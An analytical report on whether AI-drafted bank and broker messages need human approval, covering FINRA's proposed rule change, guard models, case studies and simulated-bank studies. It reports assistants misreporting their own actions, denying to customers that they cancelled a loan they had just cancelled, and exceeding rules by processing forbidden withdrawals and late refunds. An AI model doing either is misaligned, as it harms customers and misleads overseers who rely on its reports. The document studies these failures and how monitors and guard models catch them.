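US brokers, unlike banks, must already have a person approve certain messages, but FINRA wants to relax this requirement. Under Regulatory Notice 26-14 (9 July 2026), a registered principal would no longer have to approve each retail communication before use. Each firm would decide which categories need that approval. *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (freewritings.law, 2026), a summary by lawyers, calls this one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise the review of brokers' communications.

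FINRA would add eight factors to the rule for firms to consider when they make this decision. The list is not exhaustive:

1. how complex the product or service is, and how familiar the firm or its representative is with it
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people paid to work on it and people who endorse it
3. whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services
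4. whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another company
5. whether it appears to be tailored to a specific audience or person
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
7. the medium and the method of distribution
8. whether earlier reviews found problems with the communications of the firm or its representatives

None of the factors is specific to AI, and the one about qualifications is awkward to apply to a model. FINRA suggests that firms using generated text may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool.

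In return for this choice, each firm would need written procedures that suit its business and are reasonably designed to make its retail communications meet the content standards, which would not change. A firm that did not review everything before first use would have much the same training and checking duties as already apply to messages for institutional investors. It would also have to keep evidence that it follows its procedures and give that evidence to FINRA on request.

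For example, a broker might require a principal to approve any email that recommends a fund, but let an invitation to try the firm's app go out after an automatic check. Both need a principal's approval today. A firm could also keep approving everything, and FINRA expects that some may find this cheaper or more suitable than designing a risk-based system.

FINRA gives several reasons for the change. Some concern social media, where it has become hard to distinguish a fixed post from a live conversation. Others concern AI, starting with the difficulty of telling which rule a generated message falls under. When a chatbot gives one customer a promotional answer, nobody can know whether it will give the same answer to 25 more within 30 days. FINRA adds that the speed and volume of generated communications make such problems worse.

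People who responded to FINRA's earlier requests for comment also said that requiring a principal's approval fits badly with extensive use of AI to review communications. A principal must still approve every draft the rule covers, however good the software becomes at checking them. FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a firm's supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. Under the proposal, one model could therefore write a promotional email and another check it, with no person reading it before customers do.

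The comment period ended on 11 September 2026. FINRA does not appear to have filed the rule change with the SEC by early December, so the current rule still applies.

### State regulators and other commenters

State securities regulators oversee brokers alongside FINRA and the SEC. Corso (2026), in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*, reported in September that a coalition of them had urged FINRA to monitor more closely how brokers use social media and AI to communicate with the public. The year before, in a comment on FINRA's general review of its rules, their association, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA, 2025), wrote that modernisation should be "narrow and targeted" and should prioritise investor protection. It is hard to describe ending a general requirement for approval as a narrow change.

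State regulators have good reasons to be wary of the proposal. The present rule is easy to enforce because an examiner can check the firm's records for a principal's name and a date of approval. Under the proposal, the examiner would have to judge whether the firm's procedures were reasonably designed, perhaps long after customers acted on the message. The firm also saves money whenever it classifies a message as low-risk, so it has an incentive to underestimate the risk.

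FINRA had explained its reasoning on investor protection in the July notice. Firms would remain fully responsible for their communications, and principals could review the riskier ones more rigorously. FINRA acknowledges that some communications may receive less oversight, but it does not expect "any material loss of investor protections".

That expectation is plausible, but FINRA gives little evidence for it beyond its staff's experience that communications differ greatly in risk. The notice has no figures on how many errors principals catch before use, which are needed to estimate the effect of removing that check. FINRA is less confident about a related proposal to let firms publish certain fund rankings before filing them with its staff, and concedes that investors might act on false or misleading information before anyone corrects it. The same could happen with a promotional email that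 no principal has read. However, principals had already approved the filed communications in which FINRA's staff found so many faults, so investors may lose only modest protection.

Some commenters supported the change. The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) argued that FINRA designed the approval rule for firms that produced a countable number of separate communications, whereas firms now generate them "at machine speed". Uniform approval gives the same attention to items of very different risk. But the council also asked FINRA to confirm that the qualifications factor applies to the reviewer of record, since the author and reviewer of generated text are no longer connected in the usual way. FINRA would do well to accept this request. Otherwise a firm might cite the expertise of the people who tested its model when the person responsible for a message knows little about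 the product.

Sarthak Gupta, who works in model risk and commented in a personal capacity, thought both sides should instead be asking whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system.

### Sorting five messages

Classifying actual messages is harder than agreeing that approval should depend on risk. The table below applies the OCC's tiers to five examples, assuming the system would send each one by itself. The OCC wrote the tiers for whole uses of AI at US banks, so applying them to single messages, including one from a bank in the EU, is only an illustration.

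| Message | Harm if it is wrong | Can the firm put it right? | Plausible tier | Approval before sending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your balance is €1,240.16." | The customer may overspend and pay a charge | Usually, by refunding the charge | 3 or 2 | No, if ordinary code inserts the figure |
| "Withdrawing cash abroad is free with your card." | Customers pay fees they did not expect | Yes, but perhaps for thousands of people | 2 | Once, for the standard wording |
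| "Yes, you are still within your 14-day withdrawal period." | The customer may take a second loan and be unable to cancel the first | Only if the bank honours its mistake | 2 | Yes, at least until code calculates the date reliably |
| "We have rejected your complaint and will not refund the €900." | The customer may give up money the bank owes | Only if someone reopens the case | 2, or 1 if the model made the decision | Yes |
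| "Now is a good time to move your savings into our growth fund", to 5,000 customers | Customers may lose part of their savings | Rarely | 2 or 1 | Yes, and for a US broker the present rule requires it |

Even the tier for a balance message is open to dispute. It cannot be Tier 4, because the system uses the customer's financial data. Whether it is Tier 3 or Tier 2 depends on what the OCC means by "agent-initiated". If the phrase covers everything an agent sends to customers, then a balance message and a refusal of a complaint are both in Tier 2, and the tiers do little to help decide which of them a person should read. If it covers only messages the agent sends unprompted, then the example doesn't cover the loan reply, because the customer wrote first, and the bank has to weigh the other factors to place it.

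Two reasonable compliance officers could disagree about the loan reply, with one seeing a short factual answer that software can calculate and the other a statement about a legal right that expires. The risk depends largely on whether the bank can reverse an error, which is partly up to the bank. If it promises to honour any withdrawal date its system gives, a customer wrongly told "yes" loses nothing.

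A wrong "no" is worse in that the customer probably never finds out. She keeps a loan she could have cancelled and doesn't complain, so the bank doesn't learn of the fault. A bank that held only the "yes" answers for approval, because those commit it to something, would be protecting itself more than its customers. The person scoring the harm therefore has to be clear about whether it falls on the bank or the customer.

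The message about cash withdrawals shows a weakness of classifying messages one at a time. An error of €4 is small for one customer, but if 20,000 customers rely on it, they lose €80,000 in total. The correct answer is the same for everyone with that card, so an employee can approve the wording once and the system can reuse it word for word until the fee changes. This doesn't work for answers that depend on the customer's circumstances, and it gives up some of the flexibility for which the bank bought a language model.

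The complaint's tier depends on whether an employee or the model decided it. If an employee rejected the complaint and the model only wrote the letter, the reviewer needs to check that the letter matches the decision and includes instructions for appealing. If the model also made the decision, the reviewer cannot judge from the letter alone whether the decision was fair. She would need the whole case file and probably more than ten minutes.

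The fund promotion is the clearest case for approval, and approving it takes little work because a single review covers all 5,000 copies. If the model writes a different version for each customer, however, the broker could argue that it is sending 5,000 pieces of correspondence, which no principal has to approve beforehand. The proposal would require the broker to consider tailoring as a risk factor, but FINRA does not state whether tailoring makes a message more or less risky. A tailored message could be more persuasive than a general advertisement, and checking 5,000 versions is harder than checking one.

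To use any such classification, the bank's software has to identify the type of each message. Sorting by the customer's question alone is risky, because a model asked for a balance might add an offer of credit. The software should therefore sort the finished draft and check the account for circumstances that change the risk, such as financial difficulty. If the result is doubtful, the draft can go to a person. But if the bank refers drafts over even slight doubt, most will still need a person's approval and the bank will gain little.

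Under the OCC's criteria, a bank may classify a use partly by its degree of human oversight, so a system whose every message an employee approves can qualify for a lower tier than one that sends messages itself. If the bank then stops reviewing the messages because the system is in a low tier, it removes the reason for the low rating. To avoid this, the bank has to rate each kind of message as if nobody would review it, and then decide whether it needs approval.

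## The case for letting the system answer customers directly

A bank that rates the risk of each kind of message as if nobody would review it may find that most kinds are safe to send without review, provided its other controls are strong. Supporters of direct answers rely on those controls. They want the bank to focus on the system that writes the messages, since a fault there affects thousands of replies, and to answer customers immediately.

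Some answers are useful only if they arrive within minutes. A traveller whose card has just failed at a hotel desk wants to know whether the bank has blocked it and how to unblock it, and even a perfect reply two hours later comes too late to help her.

Employees make mistakes too, and firms let many of them write to customers without a second person reading each reply. Even FINRA's rule for brokers doesn't require a principal to approve a reply to a single customer before it is sent. Requiring approval for every generated reply therefore holds the model to a stricter standard than the employee it replaces.

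A model repeats its mistakes, which is a reason to be stricter with it but also makes them easier to correct. Once the bank finds that the model miscounts the withdrawal period, one correction can fix every later reply, whereas a hundred employees who miscount all need retraining. The bank can also test the model before any customer writes, and more thoroughly than banks test their employees. It can ask the withdrawal question for loans signed on each of the previous 30 days, in 20 wordings, and have software check all 600 answers against the calendar.

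### From the message to the model

In his comment on FINRA's July 2026 proposal, Gupta argued that supervision has to move "from the message to the model". He wrote that reviewing a communication is a reasonable control when a person drafted it, but that when a model drafts ten thousand, "reviewing any one of them is theater".

If 24 reviewers share the bank's 10,000 daily drafts and a fault in the system spoils 20 of them, each reviewer sees fewer than one faulty draft a day on average. A reviewer who finds one corrects it and assumes it was a slip, and the next day the model makes the same mistake for other customers. Someone has to look at all the corrections together to see that they have one cause.

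Calling human review "theater" is too strong, though. A reviewer who corrects a draft protects the customer who would have received it, and the log of her corrections is one of the best ways to find the fault. The example shows that a bank can't rely on reading messages one at a time alone, but it doesn't show that the bank should stop reading them.

Gupta proposes four requirements. Before using a system, the firm would test it against the standards in FINRA's rule, with cases designed to produce prohibited claims, misleading performance figures and missing risk disclosures. It would then monitor live messages for the same failures and escalate them when they crossed thresholds set in advance, because a model's behavior can change when its supplier updates it or staff rewrite its instructions. People independent of the department that uses the system would assess it. The firm would also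 document the system's known weaknesses so that an examiner could judge its controls as a whole.

The remaining requirement is to match human review to risk. Gupta would still have a person review all performance claims and messages about complex or leveraged products, but only a sample of the rest. He therefore sides with those who want the system to answer customers directly only when the risk is low, rather than always or never.

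He also says the industry doesn't need to invent this discipline, and cites the federal guidance on model risk management. That guidance doesn't cover generative AI, though, and its methods are hard to apply to letters. A bank can check a credit score against whether the borrower later repaid, but a reply to a complaint has no single correct version to check it against.

### The controls that replace approval

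A firm may be held responsible for a chatbot's false statement just as for an employee's, so before it stops requiring human approval, it needs to know what each of its other controls misses.

The tightest control is to use fixed templates, so that the model selects a reply instead of writing one. When a loan customer asks about withdrawing, the model selects "Your withdrawal period ends on [date]". Ordinary code then calculates the date from the loan record and inserts it. The model can no longer invent a date or promise a refund, but it can still select the wrong template, such as the one for early repayment. The reply will also be wrong if the loan record has the wrong signing date, and an error in a template's wording will appear in every reply that uses it.

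Many questions don't fit a template, so a firm can also limit the sources a model answers from. The harness gives the model passages from approved documents, such as the current fee list, and instructs it to use only those passages and to say when they don't contain the answer. Code can check that any passage the model cites exists. These measures make invented fees and products less likely, but they do little to stop the model from misapplying a real rule, and an answer that matches an outdated fee list will still be wrong.

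Rule checks in ordinary code examine the finished message. They can recalculate a date, confirm that a required disclosure is present or block an advertisement to a customer who has objected to marketing. They are reliable wherever the firm can state the rule exactly. But a check for the words "guaranteed return" passes "you really can't lose with this fund", and a date check misses "you still have plenty of time" unless the software recognises it as a claim about a deadline.

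A guard model can catch such paraphrases because it responds to meaning as well as exact words. It can also flag a reply that is rude, evasive or off topic. But it makes mistakes too, and it may miss the same errors as the drafting model, as the guard in Huyut's simulated bank apparently did with the loan deadline.

Before the system moves money, it can show the customer a summary and wait for her to confirm. She knows whom she meant to pay and how much, so she is well placed to notice a wrong name or an extra zero. But if she asks about the bank's rules because she doesn't know them, she can't notice a false answer. Confirmation also doesn't help a customer whom a fraudster has already persuaded to make the payment.

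Transferring a customer to staff helps with questions the system can't handle, but only if someone or something recognises the difficulty. A transfer can happen because the customer asks for a person, the software finds no relevant passage, or the firm sends certain subjects, such as bereavement, straight to an employee. A confident wrong answer triggers none of these, because the customer accepts it and leaves. A transfer is also only useful if an employee is free to take it.

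Checking a sample of messages after they are sent protects only later customers, by revealing faults that recur. If the fault that causes errors in 20 messages a day affects only questions about contractual rights, a random sample of 1 percent of all messages will take five days on average to include a faulty one. A random sample of 10 percent of the messages about contractual rights will take half a day on average. Either way, the employee who reads the message still has to notice that it is wrong.

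Combining these controls can remove the error that a reviewer was supposed to catch. If code calculates the loan customer's date and a template states it, no model counts the days, and an employee who checks the reply before it goes out only repeats a calculation that software does better. The case for sending such messages directly is very strong. It is much weaker for the letter that refuses a €900 refund, because no calculation can establish whether the refusal is fair.

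### Ryt Bank's assistant

Ryt Bank, a digital bank in Malaysia, lets customers make payments and ask questions in a chat. In *Banking Done Right*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe how its assistant works. Their account is detailed but not independent, because they built the assistant and work for the bank, its technology partner YTL AI Labs and Universiti Malaya.

The assistant consists of four agents. They all use the same language model, ILMU, which the developers trained themselves, and each has a small add-on for its own task:

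- The Guardrails agent screens what the customer writes and blocks attempts to manipulate the system or obtain private data.
- The Intent agent works out what the customer wants and passes the request on. Its developers trained it on about 100,000 examples, including misspelled and mixed-language requests such as "tsfr 200 to bank acc".
- The Payment agent turns a request into a transfer.
- The FAQ agent answers general questions about the bank and its products.

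For a payment, the agent extracts the recipient's name, the bank, the account or phone number, the amount and the reference. It can also read these from a photographed bill. Software checks that the entries make sense, for instance that the amount is above zero and the bank exists. The agent asks about anything missing. The bank's systems then check the payment against the balance, the transfer limits and the anti-money-laundering rules. Finally, the customer sees a summary and must approve, decline or edit the payment. Above 250 ringgit (roughly €50), she must also identify herself with a second factor such as a fingerprint.

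Chua and colleagues call this step "human-in-the-loop", but the human is the customer. No employee approves the transfer, or any of the replies.

The FAQ agent has weaker protection. It rewrites a vague question into a complete one, searches a store of approved material, ranks the results and writes an answer from the best passages. Its instructions forbid it to speculate or go beyond those passages, but they also allow it to answer general banking and financial questions from "common financial knowledge", which contradicts that restriction. The answer then goes to the customer without the confirmation step that protects payments.

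The developers describe the assistant as the world's first regulator-approved deployment of conversational AI as a bank's main interface. Malaysia's central bank and finance ministry licensed Ryt Bank, and regulations there require an explicit action by the customer for every transfer and set the second-factor thresholds. But the paper doesn't give the terms of the approval or any accuracy level the regulator required, so it is poor evidence that a regulator has examined unreviewed answers and found them accurate enough.

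At the time of the paper, the assistant had more than 50,000 users and processed about 80,000 transactions a month. In the bank's logs, hallucinations occurred in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases, mainly when the FAQ agent had too little context. The bank tolerates a rate of up to 0.5 percent in payments and other high-stakes tasks, and up to 2 percent in harmless general answers. On 80,000 transactions, the 0.5 percent limit would allow 400 faulty payment drafts a month, so the customer's confirmation matters a great deal.

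The overall hallucination rate may understate the FAQ agent's own rate. If the agent handled a quarter of all cases and produced every hallucination, an overall rate of 1.4 percent would mean that 5.6 percent of its answers contained one, far above the bank's own limit. Chua and colleagues don't report the agent's share of cases or explain how hallucinations were identified.

They also tested the system on 2,000 conversations that a language model drafted and experts corrected, comparing ILMU with two OpenAI models and two Google models. They published only scores scaled between 0 and 1 for accuracy, speed, cost, language and risk. These scores show how the models rank but not how many answers were wrong.

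To protect privacy, the assistant discards the customer's messages, the extracted details and its own decisions when a session ends, which makes later supervision harder. The developers still promise a full audit trail and cite production logs, but they do not explain what the logs keep, so it is unclear whether the bank could trace everyone who received a wrong answer.

### FinGuard, a guard model for financial rules

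Most guard models screen for general harms such as violence or hate speech, but a reply can break financial law without containing any of these. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on financial regulation instead. Most of the researchers work for the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

The researchers started with 3,120 public documents from China's financial regulators. A large language model extracted prohibited behaviours from each document, software grouped the behaviours, and three senior financial experts corrected the groups. This produced 11 categories of violation with 35 subcategories. The categories include misconduct in lending, money laundering and breaches of consumer rights.

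Next, a language model generated roughly 14,000 questions in which a user seeks help with a violation. It rewrote each one three times to disguise the intention, for example by posing as a compliance officer or burying the request in jargon. For every violating question, it also wrote a similar-looking legitimate one, so "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". Without such pairs, a guard could learn to flag questions just because they contain the word "fabricate".

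Several models then answered the questions, including some whose safety training other developers had removed, so that the data would contain plenty of bad answers. A group of models labelled the answers by majority vote. For the test set, the researchers held back 1,050 question-and-answer pairs, and the three experts checked the labels. They agreed at first on 86.9 percent, revised 108 labels after discussion and discarded 30 pairs they couldn't settle. Of the remaining 1,020 answers, 315 broke the rules. In 2.9 percent of the pairs, an innocent question received an answer that broke the rules, so a firm that screens only what customers ask will miss some violations.

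FinGuard is a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters. It first learned from nearly 500,000 labelled examples, then trained against itself by alternately writing questions and classifying them. It earned a reward for each correct classification. Its reward for writing a question was highest when it classified that question correctly about half the time, which kept the practice questions from being too easy or too hard.

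The results are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of violations a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are justified.

| Model | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.23 | 85.43 |
| FinGuard without training against itself | 84.13 | 84.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.26 | 64.09 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 35.50 | 73.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, the model FinGuard started from | 16.69 | 22.91 |

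The answers column matters more for customer messages, and training the model against itself added less than one point there. FinGuard also had an advantage over the other models because its training data came from the same process as the test.

Dou and colleagues don't report separate rates for detection and false alarms, but the size of the test set limits what these can be. With 315 violations among 1,020 answers, a score of 85.43 could come from a guard that catches three quarters of the violations and raises no false alarms, or from one that catches all of them and wrongly flags 15 percent of the compliant answers. If the two parts of the score are equal, the guard catches 85 percent of violations and wrongly flags 6.5 percent of compliant answers.

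Suppose a bank's model breaks a rule in 100 of 10,000 daily messages, and the guard performs as in that last case. It stops 85 violations and lets 15 through. It also stops about 640 compliant messages. Fewer than one in eight of the messages it holds are violations, but employees would read about 730 messages a day instead of 10,000. False alarms might also be rarer in practice, because most customers' questions don't resemble requests for help with fraud.

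A second experiment tested FinGuard on 100 violating questions, which experts wrote from ten policy documents whose sources were new to it. FinGuard scored 68.42, then 93.62 after more training against itself using those documents. Since every question was a violation, there could be no false alarms, and the scores mean that FinGuard caught 52 of the 100 before the extra training and 88 after it. That is a large improvement, and the training needed no hand-labelled examples. But a guard that flagged every question would have scored 100, so the experiment can't show whether FinGuard also became more likely to flag innocent customers' questions.

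FinGuard covers only Chinese rules in Chinese, and rules change after the documents are collected. Its developers also didn't test it against general techniques for manipulating language models. A more basic limit for the bank in the loan example is that FinGuard checks for answers that help someone break the rules, and it uses only the question, the answer and the definitions of the violations. Without the loan record, it could pass the wrong "yes" about the withdrawal period as compliant.

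### Klarna's assistant

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the most famous case of a financial firm letting a model answer customers directly. It owns an authorised bank under Swedish supervision, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In a release carried by FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the company claimed that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as with human agents.

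The release also said that the assistant resolved customers' problems more accurately, and cited a 25 percent drop in repeat inquiries. That drop is the closest thing to a public accuracy figure for the assistant, but it is an indirect measure. Fewer repeat inquiries are a good sign because people write again when an answer doesn't work, but customers who believe a false answer don't write again either.

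In May 2025 Klarna partly changed course. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting human agents again. The new pilot had only two agents at that point, according to *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки* in the Ukrainian outlet Mezha, although some headlines made the change look like a retreat from AI. Klarna planned to recruit students and people in rural areas to work remotely. Siemiatkowski wanted customers always to know that they could reach a person.

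Klarna's own figures from the same month showed steady customer satisfaction, while its customer service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years, according to CX Dive. The two accounts could both be true, because an average can stay steady while a minority of customers with difficult problems fares much worse. International Business Times' *AI Layoffs Backfire*, looking back in July 2026, supports this reading. It reports that the chatbot handled routine enquiries efficiently but struggled with cases that needed judgement, empathy or problem-solving.

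This was mainly a failure of service. Customers with unusual problems couldn't easily get help, which transferring them to staff would address. Requiring employees to approve each reply would not have solved this, because approving a polite and correct reply doesn't resolve an unusual dispute. Some customers may also have received false answers, but Siemiatkowski didn't mention any in his reported remarks.

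The assistant's workload kept growing after the change. Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) reports Siemiatkowski as saying that by November 2025 it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. The following February, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, he predicted that Klarna's staff would fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, mostly because the company would not replace people who left. He expected jobs that depend on human relationships to remain, but his examples were employees who deal with retailers and business partners.

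In November 2026 Klarna launched a separate personal assistant for shopping, bookings and everyday administration, at first for a small group of users. It drafts replies to the user's emails "for approval", according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*. Shoppers who pay with Klarna through another company's AI agent must also review and confirm each purchase, according to The Paypers' *Adyen adds Klarna to AI agent checkout*. So Klarna lets one system answer service questions without an employee's approval, but asks for customers' approval when software writes in their name or spends their money. This division is sensible because customers can judge their own emails and purchases much better than a statement about Klarna's terms.

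### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot and chatbot

In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. It soon reversed the decision. International Business Times' *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026) says it did so because the plan had met with opposition and call volumes had not fallen as the bank expected. The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams* attributes the reversal to pressure from the main finance union.

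Critics of automation often cite this episode, but neither reason for reversing the job cuts concerns false answers. The bank had misjudged how many employees it would still need. Wrong or useless answers from the bot could still have contributed, since customers who get them may call again and keep the call volume high. To find out, the bank would have to compare how often customers called back after speaking to the bot with how often they called back after speaking to an employee.

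The bank has since let AI handle far more of its customer service. Its chatbot, Hey CommBank, launched in late 2024, and by May 2026 it was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The bank's wider AI platform managed more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. By July, hundreds of people who staffed the bank's online chat for an outsourcing company in Johannesburg had reportedly lost their jobs. The bank also has an agent that directs customers to the right kind of support, and that month it was preparing to extend the agent beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

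Job losses are a poor measure of how well the technology works. Of about 120 further roles that the bank cut in April 2026, only six were "impacted by automation", according to a union statement in The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*. The nine-in-ten figure is more informative, but it measures how often the chatbot finished without help. Depending on how the bank counts, it could include customers who gave up or left satisfied with a wrong answer.

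In May 2026 the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, also announced Companion, a tool in which AI agents answer customers' questions about their own finances. A wrong answer about a customer's finances can cost them more than a wrong answer about a branch's opening hours, so the bank will need to check a sample of Companion's answers against customers' accounts, even if no one complains.

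## How often drafts are wrong, and in what ways

Commonwealth Bank could learn how often the Companion tool is wrong by checking a sample of its answers against customers' accounts. All three views of draft-only mode depend on this kind of error rate. Hardly anyone would want to send drafts unread if one in ten misled a customer, but few banks would pay 24 reviewers to look for one misleading draft in a million. Firms rarely publish their error rates, so most of the evidence comes from simulated banks.

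### Kinds of error

An overall error rate combines mistakes that have little in common. Each example below could appear in a reply to the loan customer.

| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Withdrawing costs €25", when the bank charges no such fee | The fee list |
| Wrong calculation | "Yes, you are still within your 14-day withdrawal period" | The signing date and the rule for counting days |
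| Outdated policy | "You can only withdraw by post", when the bank's app now accepts withdrawals | The current manual |
| Omitted warning | Instructions for withdrawing that don't mention she must repay the money | A list of what the message must contain |
| Advice the firm may not give | "Put the money into our growth fund instead", from a bank that hasn't checked whether the fund suits her | The rules on advice and the customer's file |
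| Another customer's data | Her husband's account balance | The list of people with access to the account |
| False report of an action | "We have not cancelled your loan", after the system has cancelled it | The log of actions |

A careful reader might notice the unsuitable advice from the text alone. To find the other errors, she has to check the draft against other sources, a different one for each error.

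A hallucination rate covers only some of the errors in this table. A reply that omits a required warning may contain no hallucination, so a bank could truthfully report very few hallucinations even if many of its messages were defective.

### Huyut's simulated bank

Huyut's simulation, the source of the loan example, provides the most detailed evidence on banking rules. The simulated bank's assistant has thirteen tools that make changes, such as cancelling a loan or refunding a fee, and six that only look up information. The manual's rules fall into eleven groups, most of which paraphrase EU law.

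Huyut wrote 39 situations to test these rules, each in two wordings and each with and without pressure on the model, for a total of 156 cases. In the pressured versions, the customer is in a hurry and threatens to move her accounts, and the model's instructions add that the bank judges it on satisfaction and sales. Four open models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B) handled every case in five harnesses, which produced 3,120 short conversations, or episodes. The customer wrote twice in each episode, and if the right answer was no, her second message asked for an exception.

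An ordinary program scored the episodes from the log of actions and the messages sent. It recorded a violation if the assistant did or said something the manual forbids, and an over-refusal if the assistant failed to do something the manual requires, such as processing a permitted withdrawal. It counted episodes with neither as correct.

| Harness | All cases correct | Loan withdrawals correct | Unauthorised payments correct |
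|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's workflow runs all lookups beforehand | 90.5% | 69% | 71% |
| The model chooses its own lookups and sees the full manual | 88.8% | 67% | 69% |
| The model chooses its own lookups and has to search the manual | 87.3% | 71% | 69% |
| The model sees the full manual and 80 old entries about the customer | 88.5% | 67% | 60% |
| The model sees the full manual, and a second copy of it reviews its work | 92.1% | 67% | 88% |

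The harness made little difference on average, but it mattered a lot for some models. Qwen3.8 Flash Next was the best of the four with a reviewer (93.6 percent correct) and the worst when it had to search the manual (82.1 percent). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about equally well in every harness. The test for whether harnesses affect models differently fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this pattern is only suggestive. Still, a bank would be unwise to choose a model by its score in a harness other than the bank's own.

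The model broke a rule in 17.1 percent of the episodes in which its search of the manual found no relevant section, compared with 10.3 percent of those in which it found one. Pressure from the customer made little difference to how often it broke a rule.

### Where the failures were

The models followed most of the rules well. In seven of the eleven groups, they were right at least 93 percent of the time in every harness except the one with search, and they never skipped an identity check.

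Most of the failures involved dates. Of the 287 episodes with a violation, 154 involved withdrawals that the manual forbids. In another 56, the assistant refunded an unauthorised payment after the 13-month limit for reporting it. Together, these two kinds of failure account for nearly three quarters of these episodes.

The six withdrawal cases in Huyut's test were a six-day-old mortgage and the five loans of different ages, one of them signed 15 days earlier like the loan in the example. About a third of these episodes failed, as one would expect if the models got two of the six loans wrong almost every time and the other four right. If so, the models repeat the same error for the same loans rather than miscounting at random.

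Huyut's totals also imply that all the failures in this group were withdrawals the assistant allowed but should have refused. At least it apparently never refused a customer who still had the right to withdraw, a mistake that is harder to discover.

The reviewing copy of the model, which could block actions as well as messages, reduced violations from 9.6 to 6.4 percent. Over-refusals did not rise, although Huyut had predicted they would. This copy blocked something in 14.1 percent of episodes, and the system processed 1.8 times as much text as before.

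The reviewer raised the share of correct cases on unauthorised payments from 69 to 88 percent, perhaps because a one-day error rarely matters over 13 months. It made no difference on loan withdrawals. A second check by the same model is an inexpensive way to catch slips, but it does not protect against a rule that the model consistently gets wrong.

These figures don't estimate how often a real bank's drafts are wrong, because the bank and its customers were simulated and some rules in the manual are stricter than the law. For example, the assistant must refuse to sell a complex product to an unsuitable customer, while EU law requires only a warning. The models were also of moderate size and ran without their reasoning mode, so a stronger system might get the loan right.

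The figures cover actions as well as text. In most of the violations, the assistant cancelled a loan or paid a refund, which a system that can only write drafts cannot do. Such a system could still make the same counting error in a letter, but the study doesn't show how often.

### Messages that deny an action

In 26 percent of the episodes with a violation, the assistant told the customer it had not done something it had just done. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal, then denied having done so when the customer asked for an exception. This happened in about 75 of the 3,120 episodes.

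This happened most often when the model returned its list of actions and its message in a single reply, and it accounted for 41 percent of the violations in that harness. This was partly because the model had to list the actions before writing the message and couldn't revise the list afterward. In several episodes, the model miscounted the days, listed the withdrawal, and then corrected the mistake in its message to the customer, but the withdrawal stayed on the list and the system carried it out. A harness that asked for the message first, or let the model revise its list, might avoid some of these cases.

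Two language models identified the denials by comparing each message with the log, and Huyut counted only those that both had flagged. He also labelled 100 episodes himself without seeing the models' labels and mostly agreed with them. The exact share is uncertain because the script had every customer with an invalid request ask for an exception, whatever the assistant had said before, which may have made denials more likely. The assistant very rarely made the opposite error of claiming to have done something it had not.

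The message states the rule correctly, so even a reviewer who counts the days correctly will approve it unless her screen also shows the action log. The customer then believes she still has a loan that the bank has cancelled.

### Correct results with missing steps

Most omitted warnings leave no trace in a customer's account, so a test of the final result alone will miss them. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the result and the process separately. It has 120 customer service tasks, 20 in each of six regulated fields, including banking and insurance.

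In one task, a customer tells her bank by phone or chat that a cash machine gave her $60 but debited $100. If the bank requires written confirmation of such reports, US law obliges it to tell her so, and to give her the address, when she makes the report. An assistant can file the dispute correctly but omit this notice, and the customer may then never send the confirmation because she doesn't know the bank requires it.

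To score the process, the researchers extracted 53 requirements from published regulations and turned them into checks. Ordinary code checks the order of steps and the use of tools. A language model checks the conversation against requirements about wording, such as whether the assistant promised too much. A run fails if it fails any check, however minor.

Seven models each attempted all 120 tasks. They achieved the right result in 69.3 percent of the 840 runs, but did so with a compliant process in only 13.8 percent. The gap was widest in banking, where 132 of 140 runs had the right result but only 8 of those also had a compliant process. The best model, GLM-5.1, achieved both in 21.7 percent of its runs, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 20.8 percent. The strongest models may do better, since the OpenAI models tested are all older than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which were used to judge the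 wording.

Some of the checks behind the 94 percent figure reflect a company's own procedure rather than the law, such as reading an insurance policy's summary before checking who may report a claim. The experts who reviewed the requirements were also software engineers, not lawyers. The figure therefore does not measure how often AI banking conversations break the law. The judge does not seem to have been too strict, though. Another engineer read 120 of the conversations and found 27 compliant, while the judge passed 33. This comparison is only a weak test, because the researchers used the same conversations to improve the judge's instructions.

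In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, the model could prepare a form but not submit it, and the software submitted it once the simulated customer had confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, it passed both tests in 18.3 percent of tasks, compared with 20.8 percent when it could only prepare them, leaving aside the checks on submission. The difference could easily be due to chance. Taking away a model's ability to act limits the damage it can do, but it doesn't make the model include the warnings, so a person or another system still has to catch the missing ones.

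### Long banking tasks

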